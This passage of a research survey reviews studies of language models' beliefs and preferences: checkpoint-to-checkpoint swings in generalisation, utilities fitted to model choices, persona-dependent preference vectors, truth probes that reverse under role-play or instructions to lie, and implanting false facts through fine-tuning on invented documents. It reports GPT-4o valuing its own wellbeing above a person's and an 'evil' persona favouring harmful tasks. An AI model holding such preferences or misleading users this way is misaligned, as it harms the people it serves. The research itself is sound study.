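Amin compared finished models. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-Training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) instead followed individual base models with between 7 and 70 billion parameters through training, using checkpoints (copies of the weights) that the developers of OLMo3 and Apertus had saved.

In one test, the prompt gives obvious claims with correct labels ("The Renaissance began in Japan" is labelled false), and the model has to label less obvious ones. Some are surprising truths, such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than a year there, and others are misconceptions, such as that frogs are reptiles. A model that judges claims by how true they sound will do badly. Wen and colleagues found that the model switched back and forth between checkpoints, sometimes getting such claims right and sometimes labelling them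 by how they sound, so further training did not steadily make it better at telling true claims from false ones.

The switches can be abrupt. In one arithmetic test, the answers to the examples in the prompt run 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the model has to work out the next sum instead of continuing the series. OLMo3-32B scored 81% after 2.17 trillion training tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion, and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion.

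A wrong label for the claim about Mercury doesn't prove that the model lacks the fact. Someone who knows astronomy and someone who relies on common sense would label the obvious claims the same way, so a predictor that averages over possible authors should give weight to both. But this doesn't explain the switching between checkpoints, because the prompt contains the same evidence about its author at each one.

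Another test measures what a model knows about a persona. The prompt contains 90 to 102 questions and answers about a historical figure's life, without the figure's name. For example, the speaker travels under the alias "Wolf" and has a dog called Blondi. The model must infer that this is Adolf Hitler and then answer other questions about him, such as his doctor's name. From 2 trillion training tokens onwards, OLMo3-32B gave the right name about 90% of the time, but its accuracy on the other facts swung between 20% and 95% at neighbouring checkpoints.

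The author model identified the writer reliably, but the network did not always connect that identity with what it had stored about him. The size of the swing is uncertain because Wen and colleagues used only five test questions for each figure, with 200 sampled answers to each. A change in the answers to two or three questions could account for much of it.

They also checked several less interesting explanations. The same checkpoints performed steadily on ten common datasets, so the models had not become worse in general. The switches appeared in the probabilities of the right and wrong answers as well as in which answer was more probable, except in the persona test, where the model writes its own answer. One more training step hardly changed the results, even at a high learning rate, which suggests that the switches were not momentary jitter. Averaging the weights of five checkpoints reduced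 the switching but didn't remove it.

Wen and colleagues conjecture that the cause is limited capacity. Circuits that generalise compete for space with shallow ones that the network learned early, and the data in each stretch of training may determine which prevail. As evidence, they continued training one OLMo3-32B checkpoint on selected data and could make it settle on either doing the arithmetic or continuing the series. Larger models also generalised more often, as one would expect if space were short, but this advantage disappeared when they compared models that had used the same amount of computation. No single switch controls generalisation across datasets, since a checkpoint that fails on one often does well on another.

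This complicates the compression argument. Training loss can fall smoothly while the way the network reaches an answer keeps changing. Even a model that stores a fact only once may be able to use it in some contexts but not in others, and which contexts work may depend on when training stopped.

### Consistent mistakes

Correct answers in two languages are poor evidence that a model stores a fact only once. If it had separate records of a dam's height for English and French text, its answers would still agree whenever both records were correct. The same mistake in both languages is better evidence, because separate records are less likely to contain the same error. If a model wrongly gives the dam's height as 45 metres in both languages, it probably uses one record, although it could have learned a common misconception twice.

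Wolfram and Schein saw gpt-4o repeat mistakes across phrasings and languages. By this reasoning, that suggests it uses the same store of facts to predict authors who write in different languages. But it also gave conflicting answers to substantially different prompts, as if it had said the dam was 45 metres high and then ranked it below a 42-metre tower. Wolfram and Schein conclude that gpt-4o's responses may not reflect a single universal world model.

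The conflicts could mean that gpt-4o has several records of the same fact, or that it has one record which some prompts fail to retrieve. The persona test gives some support to the second possibility, since a model that could name the doctor at one checkpoint and not at the next had probably not forgotten and relearned the name in between. Answers alone can't settle this, and because gpt-4o is an assistant, they also can't show how much of its consistency was already present in the base model.

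### Fitting a utility function to choices

Researchers can study a model's goals by giving it many choices and checking whether they are consistent. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of events, from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid impact that devastates the Earth. They asked 18 open and 5 proprietary models which of two events they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked about each pair in both orders and combined the results, so a model that always answers "A" picks each option half the time, which counts as indifference.

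A utility function assigns each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes that the model prefers. Because the same model may choose differently on different occasions, Mazeika and colleagues used a Thurstonian model, in which the utility of an outcome follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ( [μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ²(x) + σ²(y)] )

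Here Φ(t) is the probability that a bell-curve variable with mean 0 and variance 1 falls below t. Suppose the mean utilities of keeping, lowering and removing the dam are 1, 0.5 and 0, and each has a variance of 0.5, so the square root is 1 for every pair. The formula gives Φ(0.5) = 69% for keeping over lowering, the same for lowering over removing, and Φ(1) = 84% for keeping over removing. No set of means can reproduce circular preferences. So if the best-fitting means and variances predict a model's choices well, its preferences are close to coherent.

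The fit improved with the models' ability. The largest models had circular preferences in fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes. The utility of a gamble also came closer to the average utility of its possible results, even when the model had to supply the probabilities itself. For instance, it valued a Democratic victory in the 2028 presidential election at roughly the average for the individual candidates. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. More able models also had more similar utilities. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that overlapping pre-training data may cause this convergence, and they conclude that value systems have emerged in language models.

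If pre-training gave every large model the same goals regardless of whom it was imitating, the claim that prediction leaves goals separate would be wrong. But coherent choices alone are weak evidence of shared goals, because authors agree about many of the outcomes being compared. For example, hardly anyone would give up a kayak to have an asteroid hit the Earth. A predictor should lean towards what most authors want, according to the bit counts for shared aims, and if more than half of the authors have the same ranking, the majority's choices can't be circular. A model that chose as most authors would could therefore pass many of these coherence tests.

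Part of the rise in coherence may also come from skill with the question format. Mazeika and colleagues measured ability by accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. A model that has trouble with lettered options will do badly on the exam and will also choose erratically between "A" and "B", whatever its preferences.

Agreement among authors does not so easily explain some of the other findings. Mazeika and colleagues calculated that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. They obtained such exchange rates by fitting the curve

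U(N) = a ln N + b

to the utility of saving N people from each country. If two countries have the same a, the exchange rate is e raised to the power of the difference in b divided by a. A model that pays little attention to the number of lives has a small a, so even a slight preference between countries produces an extreme exchange rate.

The wording matters too. In a later rerun with a reworded question, GPT-4o showed much weaker preferences between nationalities and religions.

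A model's choices between "A" and "B" may also be weak evidence of what it does elsewhere. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the utility fitting in several domains, each with 136 to 168 outcomes, and reported a gap between those utilities and the models' behaviour. Its method counts an unreadable answer as half a vote for each option, so a model that often refuses to choose looks indifferent between them.

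### One ranking or several

Later tests of coherence have had mixed results, partly because they used different kinds of choices. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) had twelve models choose between investments described only by expected return and risk. Their choices were almost perfectly transitive, so a model that preferred x to y and y to z nearly always preferred x to z. But moving an investment to another place in the list could change how much a model valued it, and adding a third, clearly worse investment could change the strength of its preference between the other two.

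All twelve models avoided risk, but how strongly varied by the company that made them. Buchanan and Foster could also fine-tune an open model to have a chosen attitude to risk. Attitudes this easy to change need not come from pre-training. When a choice involves only two numbers, even a simple rule ranks the options consistently, so the transitivity may not extend to harder choices.

In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested facts and values with the same method. Seven open-weight models compared 50 items, two at a time, in each of four tasks. The models picked the city with the larger population, the isotope with the longer half-life, the funnier joke, and the person a runaway car should hit. The last task comes from the Moral Machine, an experiment on people's moral judgements. Chawla and colleagues varied the wording,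 the order and the labels of the options.

They first tested for strong stochastic transitivity. If a model chooses x over y at least half the time, and y over z at least half the time, it should choose x over z at least as often as it makes the more frequent of those two choices. The dam example meets this condition, since 84% is more than 69%. Nearly every combination of model and task violated it by more than chance would explain. GPT-OSS 20B, for instance, would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

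This refutes Mazeika and colleagues less directly than it may seem. The condition holds for any single ranking if all the options are equally noisy, but the formula in *Utility Engineering* lets the noise differ between options. If removing the dam had a variance of 7.5 instead of 0.5, the model would choose keeping the dam over lowering it 69% of the time, lowering it over removing it 57% of the time, and keeping it over removing it only 64% of the time. That violates the condition, although the means still form one ranking. Only a circle, like the one with the athlete, conflicts with both models. Such circles can be rare among 500 very different events and more common among 50 similar people.

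Chawla and colleagues propose that a model's choices mix several rankings, each coherent. They compare the model to a parliament, and suggest that its many voices come from the people who wrote the training text and those whose feedback developers use in post-training. To test this, they fitted up to five weighted rankings to each model's choices, then predicted its choices on pairs they had left out. The mixture usually did as well as a single ranking or better, and helped most with the half-lives and the moral dilemmas.

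Because some rankings have very little weight, the paper reports an effective number of rankings, e^H, where H is the entropy of the weights, computed with natural logarithms. Human choices in the moral dilemmas fit three rankings with weights of 59%, 26% and 15%, so H = 0.95 and the effective number is about 2.6.

| Model | Moral dilemmas | Jokes | City populations | Half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
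| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.9 | 1.6 | 3.0 | 4.1 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.9 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.0 | 3.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.4 | 3.5 | 4.9 | 1.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.8 | 1.9 | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.9 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 3.0 |

If beliefs were unified and goals were not, models should need close to one ranking for populations and half-lives and more for dilemmas and jokes. The data show only a weak tendency in this direction. Four models needed more rankings for the moral dilemmas than for the city populations, two needed fewer, and Gemma 4 needed one for each. Four of the 28 fits were unreliable by Chawla and colleagues' own checks, and in simulations their method became less accurate with five rankings.

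However, the several factual rankings don't seem to come from disagreement among authors. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third among the 50 cities in two of its rankings, nearly level with New York, and 41st in its main one. Few people can believe that Denver is almost as large as New York, so this looks like poor learning about one city rather than a belief the model associates with some authors. A single ranking isn't a sign of knowledge either, since Chawla and colleagues suggest that models with no knowledge of half-lives settle on one uninformative order.

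The moral rankings look more like differences between people. The main human ranking puts children and pregnant women above executives and criminals, while the second favours doctors and executives. Gemma 4 has only one ranking, which resembles the main human one (correlation 0.68). Chawla and colleagues regard this as successful alignment. If so, post-training may have unified the model's values. But Gemma 3's two main rankings matched neither human ranking, so a mixture of rankings in a model need not correspond to groups of authors.

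Models can also be inconsistent about the wishes of a single person. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked models to put numbers on preferences that people had described in words, and found that no single utility function could faithfully summarise the models' judgements. If the judgements were consistent, someone who would pay $40 for a tent and $25 for a lamp should need $15 in compensation for exchanging the tent for the lamp. So even when a model is told whose preferences matter, it may not attribute one coherent set of preferences to that person.

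### Base models and other characters

The most direct test of the claim would be to fit utilities to a base model, but base models answer the necessary questions badly. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026), three base models chose the first option listed at least 94.9% of the time in every set of questions, so the analysis excludes their answers. Averaging over both orders would make these models appear almost perfectly indifferent, but only because they had not learned the format, so the result would not be evidence that they lack goals, as the claim predicts.

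Adding sample answers to the prompt might teach a base model the format, but the samples would have to contain somebody's choices, and a good predictor would infer that person's aims from them. The coin-flip test by Marks and colleagues avoids this problem because it needs no sample choices. In that test, the assistant showed a preference and its base model did not. This result is better evidence for the role of post-training than any comparison of fitted utilities between assistants, although it covers one pair of models and a narrow kind of preference.

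Researchers can also keep the model fixed and change the character it plays. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) fits utilities separately for the Assistant and for other prompted personas. The utilities of an "evil" persona had a correlation of −0.146 with the Assistant's, where −1 would mean exactly opposite preferences, so the two rankings were almost unrelated. The same weights can therefore produce quite different preferences, even after post-training.

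In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues found similar evidence by having an assistant model, Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, imitate more than 30 politicians and other political entities. They compared the imitated preferences among 150 American policies with the preferences various models gave when answering for themselves. The imitated preferences ranged from left to right, while most models' own preferences clustered together. The shared political preferences thus belong to the models' default persona, and at least one model could represent many other preferences when asked to.

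Further training can also change a model's default choices. When Mazeika and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly, its agreement with the assembly rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. The coherent utilities of assistants are therefore consistent with the claim that prediction may not unify goals. We would expect such utilities if post-training, or the default context of a helpful assistant, selected one set of aims from the many that the model can represent. But a base model might already lean towards the same aims, so the utilities don't confirm the claim.

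Context is an imperfect way to select aims, though. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) examined three assumptions behind surveys of models' cultural values: that the values are stable, that agreement with a culture on a few issues predicts agreement on others, and that prompts can reliably make a model represent a given culture. It found significant limitations in the survey methods that rely on them.

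The language of a question may suggest a different kind of author. In the discussion of Arctotherium's *LLM Exchange Rates, Updated*, a later run with methods similar to those of Mazeika and colleagues, one commenter says that older versions of DeepSeek were much more conservative in Russian than in English, and that DeepSeek has also described Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine differently in the two languages. This is only one user's impression, but it contrasts with the mistakes that gpt-4o repeated across languages. A model may use the same record of an uncontroversial fact in both languages, yet describe a war the way each language's writers tend to.

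## What large models represent when they change roles

A model that describes a war differently in Russian and in English may have stored two accounts of it, or one account along with what writers in each language tend to say. Its answers would be the same either way, so researchers have looked at activations instead. They use probes to find a direction in the activations that separates true statements from false ones, or tasks the model chooses from those it rejects, and then have the model take on another role. If prediction rewards one set of beliefs but many sets of goals, the direction for truth should stay the same across roles, while the direction for preference should change.

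### Facts over the course of a conversation

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the marker of fact in Gemma 3 27B, an assistant model from Google. They gave the model yes/no questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". They then fitted a logistic regression probe to the activations at the answer. The probe's score φ rises with the odds that the answer is correct, and its weights define a factuality direction. Ravfogel and colleagues showed in small models that such a direction can arise in training because true statements tend to appear together.

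To track this direction through a conversation, Lampinen and colleagues calculated a margin score over a set of questions q:

margin = Σ [ φ(q, right answer) − φ(q, wrong answer) ]

Suppose one question is whether the dam is 40 metres high. If "Yes" scores 3 and "No" scores −2, the question adds 5 to the margin. If a conversation changes these scores to −1 and 1, the question subtracts 2. A negative margin means the probe now tends to score wrong answers higher than right ones.

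A direction found this way might mark the answer the assistant is supposed to give, which is usually the true one because post-training rewards correct answers. To separate the two, Lampinen and colleagues told the model it was "opposite day" and showed it two examples of reversed answers. The direction's accuracy on general facts fell from 99% to 11.8%, and the margin became negative, so the direction followed the expected answer. They then fitted a second direction to questions from both ordinary and opposite-day conversations, always labelling the true answer as correct. They used this stricter direction for their main tests.

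The model cannot have lost the facts on opposite day. Guessing would have given it about 50%, so to score 11.8% it had to distinguish right answers from wrong ones and reverse them. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (Long, Fu and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar drop in accuracy, from 97% to 10%, when Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was told to assess simple statements incorrectly. Long, Fu and colleagues suggest that the model keeps the factual content and changes only which word it outputs, though they say their probes can't prove this.

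Lampinen and colleagues next gave Gemma two scripted conversations as though it had taken part in them. In one, the assistant discusses its own consciousness, and in the other, it describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. The table shows Gemma's accuracy with no earlier conversation and after each script.

| Questions about | No conversation | After consciousness | After chakras |
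|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | 0% |

The internal direction changed in the same way. The margin for general facts stayed roughly constant, but the margins for questions about consciousness and chakras became negative in the conversations on those topics. The consciousness conversation had a similar effect when Gemma wrote its own replies.

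Some of these reversals need not involve different beliefs about the world. The answer to "Do you experience qualia?" depends on who is answering, and a character who has subjective experiences would truthfully say yes. This may also explain the lower score on identity questions after a conversation in which the assistant calls itself a god. The explanation works less well for claims about chakras, because their truth doesn't depend on who is speaking.

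Another experiment suggests that the speaker matters more than the words in the context. Lampinen and colleagues used a script in which two copies of a language model argue about whether they are conscious. After a few turns, the factuality direction swung back and forth with the speaker. By then the context contained both sides' claims, so the model was not simply marking everything in it as true.

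Stories also had much less effect than conversations. The margins hardly changed when the model's earlier reply was a science fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun. A story about a conscious language model named Gemma had more effect, but still far less than the role-play. Model size may also matter, since the changes were somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma and small in the 4-billion version. Lampinen and colleagues can't tell whether this is due to size itself or to the smallest model's difficulty using a long context.

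These results fit the picture of one table of facts with exceptions for each author. A model that has written at length as Cole would represent the crack as real without changing how it represents the dam's height. Its weights would still hold the version in which the dam is sound, because the direction can change back. Lampinen and colleagues added an exchange to the end of the chakras conversation in which the user asks for a review and the assistant criticises its own claims. The margin for the chakra questions then moved a good part of the way back, though it did not become positive.

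But on disputed questions, the factuality direction seems to mark what is true according to the current speaker, and it is not a fixed record of what the weights store. Lampinen and colleagues interpret the changes as role-play, not as changes in the model's knowledge. They tested only a few conversations, and they measured factuality after the model had received an answer, so asking the question may have influenced the role.

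### Old beliefs in a historical voice

The marker of fact moved much less when Sturgeon and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B play ten historical figures and five typical characters from the same periods. For each character, they generated 120 false statements the character would have believed and 120 false statements the character would have rejected. Darwin, for example, would have believed that a "luminiferous aether" carries light waves. If the model uses one world model for every character, both sets should look false.

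A prompt describing the character was enough to make the model identify itself as that character every time. For all 15 characters, it also gave the character's false beliefs an advantage over the other falsehoods, by 0.86 on the probe's raw scale. The two sets still had similar scores, and the character's beliefs stayed on the false side. In the smaller Qwen 3 8B, facts about a character's life gave that character's beliefs a similar advantage, but facts about other characters and encyclopedia text did not, so the advantage there came from the particular character rather than from the added text.

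Sturgeon and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama on 300 answers in each character's voice. This raised the average score of the character's false beliefs by only 0.05, on a scale where the average false statement is 0 and the average true one is 1. To test how firmly the model held these beliefs, they wrote one into its reply and had the user object that many experts disagree. The model defended the claim 14% of the time, compared with 65% for claims that both the character and modern science accept. It often withdrew a claim while still speaking as the character.

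A more thorough character-training method had a larger effect. It starts from a written description of the character's outlook and also trains the model on the character's reflections on itself. With this method, the false beliefs rose by 0.12, and the model defended them 62% of the time.

Lampinen and colleagues may have found larger changes because the assistant in their scripts states the disputed claims itself, while the historical prompts describe a person and leave the model to infer that person's beliefs. The subjects also differ. Nearly all modern writers who mention the aether agree that it doesn't exist, while people still argue about machine consciousness, so a model may have learned a stronger default about the aether. The position of the statements seems to matter less. Sturgeon and colleagues put theirs in the user's message and got nearly the same results when they moved the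 statements to the assistant's reply.

### A preference vector trained on the Assistant

For preferences, *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* uses a similar method, again with Gemma 3 27B. The researchers repeatedly offered the model two tasks and had it choose which one to complete. The 6,000 tasks included ordinary user requests, mathematics problems and harmful requests. From these choices they fitted a utility for every task, as Mazeika and colleagues had done for events. They then trained a linear probe to predict the utility from the activations x at the end of the user's message:

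predicted utility = w · x + b

The weights w form the preference vector. It gives high scores to tasks that the model tends to choose, and its predictions for new tasks had a correlation of 0.867 with the fitted utilities. The correlation was still 0.834 for topics left out of training, so the vector can predict preferences on a topic without being trained on it.

The researchers trained the vector only on choices made by the default Assistant persona. They then gave the model an evil persona, a man who takes pleasure in cruelty, and had it process 500 harmful tasks and a harmless version of each, together with replies that carried them out. On average, the harmful tasks scored 4.52 lower than the harmless ones for the Assistant but 1.15 higher for the evil persona. Since the vector was the same, the evil persona's activations must have represented harmful tasks much as the Assistant's represented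 tasks it liked.

The wording of the persona prompt alone could have caused this change. To check, the researchers trained another probe on a text encoder, a model that turns a passage into a list of numbers describing its content. This probe scored harmful tasks 3.23 lower than harmless ones with the Assistant, and still 1.01 lower with the evil persona. In a larger model, Qwen-3.5-122B, the evil persona narrowed the difference between harmful and harmless tasks towards zero but did not reverse it.

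The vector can also predict choices that the Assistant would not make, though only weakly. Its predictions had a correlation of +0.243 with the evil persona's utilities. A vector that tracked only the Assistant's preferences would have failed here, because the two personas' utilities are almost unrelated (−0.146). The predictions account for about 6% of the variation in the evil persona's utilities (0.243² = 0.059), compared with about 75% for the Assistant.

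The researchers repeated the test with every pairing of seven personas, including a mathematician, a slacker and a contrarian. In all 42 combinations, a vector trained on one persona predicted another's utilities better than the first persona's own utilities did. Personas therefore seem to represent what they want in a partly shared format.

Interventions also support this. The researchers added the Assistant's vector to the activations for one task and subtracted it from those for the other. Across six other personas, this could change how often the model chose a given task from about 5% to about 95%. In ordinary writing, the same adjustment made the evil persona's answers more evil and the contrarian's more contrarian, while the Assistant's answers stayed at the bottom of the scale for evil. The vector seems to represent something like "more of what this character favours", as we would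 expect if the model reuses one planner for every persona and takes the aim from the context.

Some writers suspect that a single agent with its own preferences underlies all the personas. If so, a vector trained on one persona might partly detect that agent's preferences when applied to another. To test this, the researchers statistically removed from the predictions whatever the second persona's utilities could explain. What remained resembled the utilities of the persona the vector was trained on (0.67) much more than the Assistant's (0.29). When they removed the first persona's utilities too, the remainder resembled the mathematician's slightly more than the Assistant's. They therefore found no clear preference common to all personas, though a test with a linear probe and seven personas could miss one.

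### Comparing facts with preferences

Both experiments used Gemma 3 27B, so we can compare their results directly. When playing a believer in chakras, the model still answered 95% of general factual questions correctly. When playing the evil persona, it ranked a broad range of tasks in an order that had almost nothing in common with the Assistant's. As the claim predicts, the model treated many of the same facts as true across roles, but its preferences changed, even though it represented them in a common format.

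However, the comparison depends on which roles the researchers chose. An assistant who believes in chakras has no reason to deny that sound needs air, whereas the evil persona's prompt reverses what the Assistant wants. The closest factual equivalent of the evil persona is opposite day, when accuracy on general facts fell to 11.8%. The chakra questions are most fairly compared with the harmful tasks, because those are the items each role disputes, and both sets reversed.

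So the markers may behave similarly, since both can change wherever the role calls for a different answer. The difference is in how much a typical role disputes, which the bit counts also depended on.

Milder personas give a little more evidence. None of the six had utilities that correlated above 0.45 with the Assistant's, although we would expect a mathematician, a slacker and an assistant to agree about nearly all of basic science. But the researchers chose these personas partly because their preferences differed, so the low correlations overstate how much a typical change of character changes preferences. The researchers also didn't test the personas on general facts. A better experiment would draw personas from real authors and give each one both the factual questions and the choices.

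### Where truth and preference overlap

An overlap in what the two probes measure also weakens the comparison. The preference vector was trained only on choices between tasks, but it separates true statements from false ones too. In Gemma, the average scores of 500 true and 500 false statements were about 1.9 standard deviations apart, and in Qwen about 1.27. When the researchers told Gemma that it was a compulsive liar, the false statements scored higher by nearly as much as the true ones had before.

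One explanation is that the Assistant prefers saying true things, and the liar's reversal is a change in that preference. This reversal is weaker evidence about the model's internal workings than the reversal with harmful tasks, because the text encoder's scores for true and false statements also reversed when the prompt contained an instruction to lie.

Alternatively, models may use one direction for everything they approve of. Lu, Song and Wang (2025), in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, asked Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct whether it supported or opposed statements such as "Abortion should be a legal option." They then found the direction along which its activations varied most, and positions along it correlated with the model's decisions at 0.892.

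They derived another direction from a purely factual task, judging whether one letter comes before another in the alphabet. They then projected the activations for the letter statements onto both directions, and the two sets of positions had a correlation of 0.995. They call the shared direction the valence-assent axis because it covers both what is good and what the model agrees is true.

Pushing the activations along this axis changed the model's reasoning as well as its verdicts. For example, the model defended the claim that "ice" comes before "house" in a dictionary by asserting that i comes before h. Lu and colleagues found such an axis in eight assistant models. In the smaller models, it followed the model's own answers more closely than the correct answers, so it probably marks agreement rather than truth. Lu and colleagues expect it to have little influence when a model isn't judging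 anything, such as when it adds two numbers.

If the factuality direction and the preference vector both contain some of this axis, they are not independent measurements. Both could reverse under a new role because both partly mark what the current speaker would endorse. The model could still use a shared store of facts to work out what that speaker would endorse. It has to use its record of the dam's height to judge whether Brandt would agree that the dam is 40 metres high, and Brandt's aims to judge whether Brandt would agree that it should stay. One axis could represent both judgments even if they depended on different information.

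Models sometimes represent truth separately from a speaker's agreement, though. Sturgeon and colleagues trained a probe to separate the falsehoods that a historical character believed from those the character rejected. The probe's direction was almost perpendicular to the truth direction, with a cosine similarity of −0.003 (1 means the same direction and 0 means no overlap). In that model, at least, researchers could distinguish what the character would believe from what is true.

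### What a probe measures

Doubts about truth probes predate these experiments. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) examined two early base models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, in which probes were often more accurate than the models' own answers. On one set of true and false claims, GPT-J's answers were right 50.4% of the time and the probe 71%. Some researchers had taken such gaps as signs that a model knows the truth and says something else.

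Liu and colleagues found that the model and the probe seldom contradicted each other with high confidence on two of their three datasets. Most disagreements occurred when at least one of them was uncertain. The model did better than the probe on some questions, and combining their predictions often worked better than using either alone. They also warned that a probe may detect a feature that the model does not use.

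Adding the preference vector to Gemma's activations controls its choices, but removing that direction left 98% to 99% of the choices unchanged. Removing a random direction changed more of them. The model must have other ways to represent what it prefers, and a change of persona could affect those differently.

Later work has shown that a probe's results depend heavily on the layer it is trained on and how the model is prompted. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on statements like "The city of Paris is in France." In layers 4 to 10 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, these probes were nearly perfect on new statements of the same kind but misclassified almost every negated statement, because they had learned something about the form of the sentence. Only probes from the middle layers handled both forms. Asking the model whether a statement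 was correct, instead of presenting the statement alone, also produced a very different truth direction.

Sturgeon and colleagues faced the same problem: in layers 24 to 30 of Llama 3.3 70B, their probe, trained on plain text, did no better than chance on statements in a chat. At layer 56 it ranked true statements above false ones 92% of the time, so they relied mainly on that layer for this model. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) reports that even irrelevant context can change a statement's score considerably, so a small shift after role-play may have nothing to do with the role.

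A probe's score also depends on which statements are labelled honest. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B pretend to be a dishonest person. They labelled its false statements as the honest ones, because the user had asked for them. On these labels, a probe that followed the truth would score near 0, and one that followed the user's expectations would score near 1. Probes trained on ordinary truths scored about 0.55, so they followed neither reliably.

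When Ying and colleagues included these statements in training with the same labels, they obtained a direction that worked well on all their datasets. This direction marks the truth as honest, except in the dishonest role, where it marks whatever fits the user's expectations as honest. Lampinen and colleagues labelled their opposite-day answers the other way and found a direction that marks the truth in both settings. The two groups used different models, but it seems likely that one network can contain both kinds of direction and that the researcher's labels determine which one a probe finds. If so, whether the marker of fact stays the same when the role changes depends partly on which marker the researcher has chosen.

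Ying and colleagues found that probes trained on facts about the real world could also distinguish true from false claims about fictional ones, such as who carried the ring in *The Lord of the Rings*. A high score may therefore mean that a claim is true within its story, and a long role-play could work like such a story. The plain stories that Lampinen and colleagues tested had little effect, perhaps because the questions afterwards were addressed to the assistant rather than to a character.

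Most of the role changes in these experiments also came from prompts. When researchers fine-tuned personas into the weights, the results for preferences were mixed. The preference vector from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct carried over to eleven fine-tuned characters. But in Qwen-3.5-122B, vectors trained on the Assistant and on a fine-tuned sadist each barely predicted the other persona's utilities, with correlations of −0.10 and 0.05. The larger model may keep its personas' preferences more separate, or this kind of fine-tuning may create a new way of representing them.

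Nearly all the models here are assistants, but the compression argument is about base models. Ying and colleagues compared the two using sycophantic answers, in which a model drops its own answer to a science question to agree with a user who claims expertise. Probes trained on other kinds of truth scored 0.74 at detecting these answers in the base version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama and 0.62 in the assistant version, where 0.5 is chance. Post-training had moved this kind of falsehood further from the others, so the markers found in an assistant may be arranged differently from those that text prediction alone produces.

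## What changes together when a model is fine-tuned

Researchers can also test this by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further on new text. This depends less than probing does on the statements and labels they choose. They train the model on something narrow and then check what else has changed. If all personas share one world model, a new fact should appear in all of their answers. If aims belong to the author model, a new aim should appear only with the persona that has it.

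Suppose researchers fine-tune a model on columns that wrongly give the dam's height as 45 metres. The model can lower its loss by changing the height it has stored, and the columns it writes as any author will then give the new figure. It can also store the error as an exception for this columnist. Or it can leave its stored facts alone and change its guess about who is writing, for instance to someone who is careless with numbers. It would then also reproduce that writer's other errors, opinions and manner. All three changes fit the training text equally well, so the researchers have to test the model on text that the training didn't cover to find out which one occurred.

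### Facts from invented documents

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, taught models false facts using documents written by another language model. For each fact, they described a world in which it was true, then generated academic papers, news articles and textbooks from that world. They fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B, an assistant model, on 40,000 of these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. They did this separately for 24 facts, ranging from plausible news to an altered law of gravity.

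In one case, Slocum and colleagues fine-tuned a model on documents saying that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. They then gave it tasks where the temperature mattered but the prompt didn't mention it, such as writing code for a smart oven, describing safety rules for a commercial bakery, or estimating what bakeries spend on oven maintenance. Models trained this way generally used what they had learned from the documents, except for the most absurd claims. They also tended to maintain the claims when a second model argued against them over four turns. When a system prompt asserted the same claim, the model gave similar answers at first but often abandoned the claim when challenged.

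The new fact therefore carried over from textbooks and news articles to code the model wrote as an assistant, as we would expect if the model draws on the same store for different kinds of text. But the documents came from many imagined authors who all agreed, so the model could instead have learned that nearly everyone believes the temperature is higher. A stricter test would teach the model a new height for the dam only in Brandt's voice, then check whether the model gives that height when it writes columns as Adams.

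The implanted facts failed where they contradicted a lot of other knowledge. One model learned that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square. It used this false law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to find the errors in a text that stated it. The correct law was evidently still in the weights, and the type of task determined which version the model used.

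Probes showed a similar difference. Ordinary truth probes mostly scored the implanted claims as true and the original facts as false. Slocum and colleagues then put 20 false and 20 true facts into a smaller model and trained probes to tell implanted falsehoods from truths. These probes caught most of the falsehoods, but missed all those about events after the model's original training data ended and three of the five about slightly earlier events. A false claim thus seems to merge with the model's other knowledge if it conflicts with little of it, and to remain distinguishable if it conflicts with a lot, as the earlier bit counts would suggest. However, Slocum and colleagues warn that a probe may be detecting something else about the invented documents, which contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text.

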